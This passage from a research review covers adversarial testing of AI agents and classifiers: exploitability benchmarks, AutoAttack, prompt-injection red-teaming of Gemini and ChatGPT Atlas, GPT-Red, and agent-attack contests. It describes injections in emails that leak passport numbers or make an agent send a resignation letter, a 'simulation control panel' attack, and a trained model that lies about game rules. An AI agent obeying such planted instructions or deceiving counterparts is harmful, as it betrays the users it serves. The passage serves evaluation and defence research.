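They used two versions of this adversary. The few-shot adversary uses the same two networks against every agent, one that imitates human moves and a value network from a separate training run. The best adversary they found also draws on the agent's suggested moves and uses the agent's value network. The table gives the margin by which each adversary beat the agents when it used four samples of the copies' moves. A win counts as 1.

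| Evaluated agent | Few-shot adversary | Best adversary found |
|---|---|---|
| IBR | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| FPPI-1 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| FPPI-2 | 0.14 | 0.41 |

The few-shot adversary made FPPI-2 look about half as exploitable as FPPI-1, but the best adversary did better against FPPI-2 than against FPPI-1. The margins of error in the last column are about 0.02, so that ranking is rather uncertain.

The two adversaries also led to different conclusions about progress. Few-shot exploitability fell during training, and by this measure IBR and FPPI-2 ended up less exploitable than an older kind of agent that only imitates people. The strongest exploit changed little during training, and it made the comparison with the imitation agent less clear. A developer who used only the few-shot adversary would have thought that training was steadily removing the agents' weaknesses.

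Anthony and colleagues consider the few-shot results the most comparable, because the borrowed networks are the same for every agent. The strength of the best adversary depends partly on the quality of what it takes from the agent, so giving every adversary the same access doesn't guarantee equally strong adversaries. An agent that judges positions well also gives its attacker better information. The imitation agent's value network, for example, was too inaccurate to support a strong attack. They replaced it with one from another run, but suspect it was still a poorer fit than the other agents' own networks.

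They also caution that in mixed-motive tests such as Diplomacy, six copies could get a good few-shot score by playing prearranged moves and uniting against any player who deviates, without being any good at the game.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Researchers who test image classifiers have tried a compromise in which everyone runs the same attack procedure afresh on each system. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that the result would not depend on the skill of the person running it. Two of its four attacks follow the gradient and set their step sizes automatically, but each is designed to increase a different measure of error. The third searches for the smallest change to the image that changes the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, searches at random and requires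 only the network's outputs. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds.

The variety of attacks is essential because any one of them can fall well short of the best attack on some classifier. One classifier still labelled 89% of images correctly under one of the gradient attacks and 0% under the other. At worst, Square Attack fell 70 percentage points short of the best attack on a classifier, and the most reliable of the four attacks fell almost 12 points short.

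Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers without adjusting anything. For 48 of them, it found lower accuracy than the developers had reported, by more than 10 points in 13 cases. For the remaining classifier, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an attack requiring much more computation. Using the same attack on every classifier therefore worked better than most developers' own tests, with a similar amount of computation. In this comparison, the most robust classifiers all used variants of adversarial training, and several defences that had been reported as better were considerably worse.

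Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, built a public leaderboard on this recipe, with more than 120 evaluations. They run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on developers' figures. They also exclude classifiers that give attackers no usable gradient, behave randomly, or solve an optimisation problem each time they label an image. These features often defeat standard attacks without making the classifier more robust. The thermometer encoding described earlier would be excluded, for example. The leaderboard's comparisons are therefore fairly reliable, but they cover only defences that suit the recipe.

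Croce and colleagues also allowed for adaptive attacks. A separate column shows the lowest accuracy anyone has demonstrated for each classifier, and outsiders can submit new attacks. The software also warns users if Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks achieved. Square Attack is a random search and has less information than a gradient attack, so its success suggests that something is blocking the gradient. They added the warning after testing a classifier whose developers had reported 52.4% accuracy. AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times reduced it to 7.4%.

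When the paper came out, AutoAttack's figure for the leader was 66.58% and the best known figure was 66.56%. This agreement offers limited reassurance, because the lower figure came from the leader's own developers, who had combined AutoAttack with a similar attack. An adaptive column is informative only to the extent that outsiders put effort into it.

AutoAttack can overstate the robustness of even a classifier that meets the entry rules, and it missed much of the weakness in the "ensemble everything everywhere" defence. Developers may also start designing defences around such a well-known recipe. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack's alterations are so easy to detect that they would rarely succeed in practice. It also warns against generalising from the small images that many benchmarks use. Researchers still use AutoAttack,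 however. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) runs it on 1,024 images per classifier and cites its fixed settings and varied attacks as reasons for its popularity.

Angliss and colleagues' benchmark already prescribes one recipe for Pokémon agents. A closer equivalent of RobustBench for co-players would run several training algorithms against every agent and publish the best exploit anyone has found.

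### Testing the adversary

A tester can check whether an attack is strong enough by giving it a weakness to find. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, do this for image classifiers as follows:

1. They take an image and keep the whole network except its final layer.
2. They make slightly altered copies of the image, some well inside the limit on alterations and others exactly at the limit.
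3. They train a new final layer to give the two groups different labels. If it separates them perfectly, every copy at the limit is an adversarial example that a good attack could find. If it doesn't, they skip the image.
4. They run the original attack on the modified classifier.
5. They also try about as many random alterations, to see whether the planted weakness was too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the developers' attacks on thirteen published defences, and eleven of the attacks failed it. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. When an attack fails the test, the developer's favourable result is no reason to trust the defence, though the failure doesn't prove that the defence is weak.

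Some defences also use a detector to reject suspicious images, and an attack could pass the basic test while ignoring it. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed test, in which the attack must find an altered image that the detector rejects.

Testers could also plant a weakness in a game agent by training a copy of the evaluated agent to blunder after a rare sequence of moves, then check whether a trained adversary finds the blunder. The copy should otherwise play as well as the original. Timbers and colleagues checked their method on agents that always call or always fold, but success against such simple agents is weak evidence that an adversary can find a rare mistake in strong play.

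The training process can also show warning signs. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) defines six that software can measure. If an attack's last ten steps account for at least 1% of its total improvement, for example, it probably stopped too early. Another indicator detects successes that the attack found and then discarded. Several widely used programs return the last altered image they tried, even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier. A game tester who keeps only an adversary's final checkpoint may likewise discard an earlier one that beat the agent.

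Pintor and colleagues also suggest removing the limit on how far the attack may change an image. An unlimited attack should always be able to succeed, so a failure points to a fault in the search. A poker tester could similarly let the adversary see the agent's cards. If the adversary still can't win, its training has almost certainly failed. Pintor and colleagues stress that a lack of warnings doesn't establish robustness, because the indicators detect only known kinds of failure.

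Repeating the training with different random seeds guards against bad luck. If one run in four would find an exploit, five independent runs all miss it 24% of the time, and ten all miss it 6% of the time. Each agent should face the same number of runs, since the best result tends to improve with more attempts. But changing the seed doesn't help with a fault that every run shares. Timbers and colleagues repeated their failed chess experiment and got similar results each time.

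Training adversaries from different starting points and with different settings addresses some of these shared faults. For example, a new starting point led to the gift attack on KataGo. In small games with hidden information, Timbers and colleagues found that the number of simulated continuations per move greatly affected the adversary's success. They lacked the resources to tune any settings for chess and Go, so their method may have fallen further short of its potential in those games.

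A retrained adversary should also do at least as well as the best stored one. If it doesn't, as happened in some of the simulated sumo contests, its training has fallen short, and the tester can restart training from the stored adversary.

Only a proof can show for certain whether an attack failed because the system was sound. Croce and Hein tested a classifier of handwritten digits whose developers had proved that it would label at least 93.32% of the images correctly under any permitted attack. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%, so no permitted attack could lower it by more than another 0.64 points. Such tight guarantees are rare for image classifiers and usually infeasible to compute for agents in large games.

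### How much training an exploit takes

When all the agents eventually lose, as the Pokémon agents did, testers can still compare them by how much training the adversary needs to find an exploit, a measure Timbers and colleagues proposed. A tester records the adversary's results as its training budget grows, which gives a budget curve. The table shows invented results for two agents.

| Adversary's training steps | Win rate against agent A | Win rate against agent B |
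|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 30% | 5% |
| 10 million | 45% | 35% |
| 100 million | 50% | 90% |

A tester who stopped at 1 million or 10 million steps would call B safer, and one who continued to 100 million would call A safer. Both results are useful, because B is the better choice if likely attackers have little computing power, and A is better if they have enough for a long search.

Scoring each agent by the number of training steps an adversary needs to beat it requires a target win rate, and the choice of target can also reverse the ranking. At a target of 25%, B ranks higher, because the adversary passes that rate within the first million steps against A but needs longer against B. At 75%, A ranks higher, because the adversary passes that rate between 10 million and 100 million steps against B but not within 100 million against A. The tester should report A's score at 75% as "more than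 100 million", because the adversary might have succeeded with further training.

A flat curve is weak evidence that an adversary has reached its limit, since a breakthrough can come suddenly, as it did for the original ring adversary against KataGo. The Diplomacy curves had not flattened. The best adversary's margin against IBR rose from 0.16 with one sample of the copies' moves to 0.25 with two and 0.34 with four, so the figures in the earlier table probably understate how exploitable the agents are.

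Testers should count failed runs when they report how much training an attack took. If each run takes 10 million steps and one in four succeeds, an attacker needs 40 million steps on average. Testers should also report both the number of games and the total computation. An agent that thinks for a long time before each move makes every training game use more computation, so it can look hard to exploit just because it is slow. This may deter an attacker who has to pay for the agent's computation, but not one who can practise against the deployed agent for free.

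### Having AI agents design the attacks

Uniform recipes are easy to compare but may not suit a particular agent, while custom attacks have required experts to study each system. Automating the experts' work could reduce this trade-off. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) automates a small part of that work by using a program to choose and combine attacks, which Croce and Hein had done by hand.

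AI agents can now do more of the work of building attacks, including writing new attack code, which Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate. In 2025, agents broke over a third of real-world defences for image classifiers. Language-model searches for prompt injections and hostile haggling instructions are closer to adversarial co-players than these attacks are. If such systems keep improving, a tester could get a custom attack for every agent without waiting for a specialist, and pay only for the computing.

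Automation still leaves doubt about failed attacks, because the 2025 attack agents' failure to break the remaining defences doesn't show which of those defences were sound. It also makes results harder to compare over time. An agent tested in the spring may score better than one tested in the autumn only because the attacker's underlying model improved between the two tests. Testers can keep the attacker's model, instructions, tools and budget constant within a comparison, and rerun the older agents whenever they upgrade the attacker. They can also plant weaknesses to see which ones each version of the attacker misses.

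An automated attacker can also keep a complete record of its attempts. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that developers' own tests are often weak partly because papers on broken defences usually describe only the attack that worked. Publishing the failed attempts too would show other testers which approaches the attacker had and had not tried.

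## Will deployed agents meet adversaries fitted to them?

A custom attack shows what a determined opponent could do to an agent. How much weight a developer should give that result depends partly on whether anyone will go to the trouble of building such an attack.

Security researchers usually assume that attackers know how a system works, and they distrust "security through obscurity", protection that lasts only until somebody discovers the design. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), adds that real attackers keep looking for new techniques and tailor them to particular targets. On this view, developers should build an adversary fitted to their agent before somebody else does.

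The opposing view is that most co-players are ordinary. A shopping agent mostly deals with shops that want to sell things, and an exploit that takes thousands of queries to a frozen copy of the agent to find may never turn up in use. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) concede part of this in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. They let contestants attacking an agent read its whole conversation and told them exactly which action to trigger, and they acknowledge that real attackers would have to find these things out for themselves.

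There seem to be no good counts of fitted attacks on deployed agents, so the dispute is mostly about how much such attacks cost and how much attackers could earn from them.

### When fitting an adversary pays

For an attacker who wants money, fitting an adversary pays if

n × g > C

where C is the cost of finding the exploit, g is the extra gain each time it works, and n is the number of times it works before the agent changes.

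Piche and colleagues provide a rough value for C. They trained a small model to exploit GPT-5 nano, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, in a simple bargaining game. This took about $300 in fees and 56 hours on one H100 graphics chip. If the chip costs $3 an hour, the total is about $468, and an exploit that gains 10 cents per deal would have to work about 4,680 times to pay for itself. A shop might recover the money in a day if all its customers use the same agent, but it would never do so from one customer's agent that it meets a few times a year.

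The number of identical copies and the stakes of each encounter therefore matter a great deal. Frequent updates help the developer if they break the exploit before the attacker recoups its cost. Query access affects C, because an attacker who can buy the same agent or download its weights can practise privately, while one who has to practise on the live service may run into usage limits and monitoring. An exploit that transfers to other agents can be used more often, and may cost less to find if the attacker can practise on a substitute.

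The formula leaves out saboteurs, who may be willing to lose money. It also applies to companies that don't think of themselves as attackers. If most buyers use the same assistant, a seller that trains its sales agent for profit will fit that agent to the assistant's habits. Piche and colleagues warn that exploitation can arise unintentionally this way, because each agent trains on its own reward.

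### Developers who attack their own agents

Some developers already train or search for attacks on their current agents. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind does this for Gemini. In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or calendar event in which an attacker has hidden instructions to pass on private information from earlier in the conversation, such as a passport number. A real attacker wouldn't know what the user had said, so Shi and colleagues developed each injection on one set of invented conversations and measured its success on another.

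Three methods generated the injections used against Gemini. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection after seeing Gemini's replies. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will comply. Beam Search adds random text to an injection and keeps the additions that raise this probability. The table shows how often the best injection from each method extracted a passport number.

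| Method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks that worked against its predecessor, including attacks through email but not through the calendar. The training nearly eliminated successful attacks that used random strings, but did much less against attacks in ordinary language.

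Shi and colleagues had first tried a large set of injections left over from Gemini 2.0, which succeeded 92% of the time on that model and 18% on Gemini 2.5. They note that stopping there would have made Gemini 2.5 seem much more robust than it was. But the leftover injections involved different tools, so fitting the attack to Gemini 2.5 doesn't explain the whole gap between 18% and 94.6%.

These attacks were also cheap. Both of TAP's results against Gemini 2.5 took 2,160 queries, and a highly successful injection against Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10. At that price, an attacker can easily afford thousands of queries, and having to start again after an update adds little to the cost. The attacker can also send the same email to many people, which is why Shi and colleagues concentrate on injections that work across conversations.

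The success rates are for the model alone, without usage limits or the safeguards Google adds to its products. When the researchers added one safeguard, a warning after the retrieved text against revealing private information, TAP's success on the calendar task fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. But they suspect the warning suits their simple one-step attacks and would do less against more complex ones. It would also hinder users who want Gemini to share private information with someone they trust.

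OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar practice for an agent that operates a web browser. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. This attacker can test an injection in a simulator and read the browser agent's reasoning and actions before choosing whether to use it. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks found this way and released it to all Atlas users. It did not publish success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the training helped.

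By July 2026 OpenAI had a more general attacker, described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). It was trained against a varied population of defending agents that were learning at the same time, much as AlphaStar trained in its league, and the training used about as much compute as some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs. GPT-Red reliably breaks the company's models up to GPT-5.5 and also works on defenders that weren't in its training. OpenAI used it to train GPT-5.6. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. In one test it got an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office to change prices and cancel other customers' orders.

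Outsiders may not yet be able to match the developers' attackers. OpenAI's browser attacker reads reasoning that the company hides from users, and few attackers could pay for training on GPT-Red's scale. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) reports that two published methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, fail completely against the strongest models because the attackers never find a successful injection to learn from. The developers' results are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks will happen, but they show which weaknesses exist. An outsider who finds one of those weaknesses by chance can exploit it without repeating the training.

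### Attacks borrowed from other models

An attacker who can't practise on an agent may be able to practise on a different one. Two public contests, run by the security company Gray Swan with government institutes and AI developers, tested how well attacks that work on one agent work on others.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest in which nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attempt per scenario, models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, and ten attempts brought most models close to 100%. Most of these models had already lost to some of the selected attacks in the contest, but the attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini,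 which had not taken part. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tended to share weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues ran the second contest, with 13 models and 41 scenarios. With a few exceptions, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer didn't reveal this to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

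Afterwards, the organisers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on every model that could handle them. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. But none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some attacks were also very general. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical attacks that told the agent it was in a simulation with a control panel, and between them they worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

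Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it to others, so the contest may exaggerate how easily attacks transfer. Forty-four attacks is also a small sample. Still, the difference between the two directions of transfer is large, and the first contest found the same pattern. An attacker can develop an injection on the most robust model available and then use it on a weaker model they have never queried. A stored library is therefore more useful to a tester if it contains attacks that have beaten strong agents.

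Such transfer isn't guaranteed in other fields. The stored ring adversary rarely beat other Go programs, although people could adapt its strategy to them.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to one-step attacks, because participants knew more than a real attacker would. This claim is too strong, because a more skilled attacker with the same information could succeed more often, and the rates are averages that include many poor attempts. The 0.5% rate for Opus 4.5 also averages over large differences between tasks, since participants found at least one successful attack in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main contest.

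### Choosing the co-player's goal

Somebody who hides instructions in an email clearly means harm, but in a mixed-motive game the tester has to choose between an adversary that seeks profit and one that seeks damage. An agent can score very differently against the two.

Suppose that an agent plays tit for tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma of exactly ten rounds, with Axelrod's scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A co-player that maximises its own payoff cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, when the agent can no longer retaliate. The agent ends up with

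9 × 3 + 0 = 27

and the co-player with 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. A co-player that minimises the agent's payoff defects throughout. The agent loses the first round and then defects too, which leaves it with

0 + 9 × 1 = 9

while the co-player gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. The saboteur thus gives up 18 points to cost the agent 18. The table compares this agent with two simpler ones.

| Evaluated agent | Agent's total against a co-player maximising its own payoff | Agent's total against a co-player minimising the agent's payoff |
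|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 27 | 9 |
| Always defects | 10 | 10 |

In the last column, tit for tat scores only one point less than the agent that always defects. It defects in nine of the ten rounds, each time because its co-player had just defected, though an observer who only counted moves might call it hostile. The prospect of such retaliation makes the selfish co-player cooperate for as long as it does. Tit for tat's score of 27 isn't a sign of bad conduct either, since it cooperated in every round and lost three points only because its co-player knew when the game would end.

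Grudger, which never forgives a defection, has much worse habits but gets the same two scores, 27 and 9. To distinguish it from tit for tat, a tester could add a co-player that defects in the first round and then always cooperates. Tit for tat retaliates once and returns to cooperation, so both players finish with 29. Grudger keeps defecting and finishes with 45, while its co-player gets 5. The less forgiving agent scores higher, so the tester also needs to look at the moves and the co-player's payoff.

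An agent's moves may not reveal its intentions. Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *M3-BENCH* that an agent may cooperate for several rounds and then exploit its partner's trust at a critical moment. They assess agents' actions, written reasons and messages to other players in 24 mixed-motive games. This can catch an agent that cooperates while planning to take advantage later, if its written reasons reflect how it chooses.

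A tester also shouldn't expect an agent to be generous to everybody. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) argue in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* that an agent acting for somebody has to protect that person's interests. For example, an agent with access to a bank account shouldn't give money away without permission, and a negotiator shouldn't settle for a halfway compromise if a better deal is possible.

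### Co-players trained against language models

Few researchers seem to have optimised a co-player against a particular language-model agent in bargaining or a social dilemma. Wang, Politi and colleagues searched for instructions that would make a haggling opponent profit, while Piche and colleagues trained the opponent itself.

In the game that Piche and colleagues used, two players divide ten coins. Each privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10, and the other values each at 1. Each player sends one message and then proposes how many coins to keep. Over ten rounds, both do best by being honest and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

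A 7-billion-parameter model trained against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B began to exploit it after about 50 training steps. One trick was to lie about the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it said that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins. GPT-OSS-120B, which the researchers had set to think only briefly, accepted this. It spent its reasoning on arithmetic without considering that the other player might be lying. GPT-5 nano accepted the same kind of lie after about 150 steps, though only one training run tested this.

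This trick emerged during training without anyone suggesting it, and the opponent was a model many times larger than the learner. But the game is small and artificial, and a model that reasoned for longer might have noticed that scissors don't beat rock.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had a different aim. They wanted to train a good buyer, but to do so they fitted it to one frozen seller. They measure success by the buyer's share of the bargaining room:

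buyer's share = (buyer's budget − price) / (buyer's budget − seller's cost)

The buyer and seller both used Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, and the software prevented the seller from selling below cost. In the deals the buyer reached, training raised its share of the bargaining room, the gap between the most it could pay and the seller's cost, from 24% to 84%. For example, if the buyer can pay up to $50 and the product costs the seller $30, a price of $35 gives the buyer $15 of the $20 gap, or 75%. The buyer learned to open with very low offers and raise them slowly while keeping the seller talking.

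They then had the buyer negotiate with GPT-5.4, which it had not met in training. The buyer's share fell to about 41%, still more than twice the 18% that the best untrained buyer obtained from the same seller. It also reached fewer deals, 75% compared with 91%. The 41% is approximate, because Liu and colleagues report the same figure for agreed deals and for an average that counts failed negotiations as zero. Both can't be right, since a quarter of the negotiations failed. Whichever is correct, much of the buyer's skill carried over to a stronger seller. A company could therefore lose money to a buyer trained on another company's sales agent, even if it lets nobody practise on its own.

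These results show that the sellers' owners would have lost most of their possible profit to a buyer that had practised, and that tests with ordinary buyers would have missed much of this loss. Driving a hard bargain isn't misconduct, and the results don't show that the sellers behaved badly.

Other experiments let both sides adapt. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a game in which a group of "crewmates" must identify a hidden "imposter" through discussion. Over several rounds, the researchers trained imposters against the crewmates, then crewmates against the new imposters. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56% after a few rounds, depending on the training run. The imposters did not find an overwhelming exploit, but the game is zero-sum, so the result is little evidence about agents that could gain by cooperating.

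In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment, language models wrote programs to play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Before each new game, each model could read its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own, which gave it more information about its opponent than almost any real attacker would have. Some models were instructed to deceive their opponents when it was to their advantage, but they did not score substantially better than those opponents. The opponents could read the deceptive programs and change their own in response, unlike the models that Piche and colleagues exploited, which were frozen.

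In all the bargaining studies, the co-player pursued its own profit. None of them seems to include a negotiator trained to hurt the other side at its own expense, like the saboteur in the Prisoner's Dilemma.
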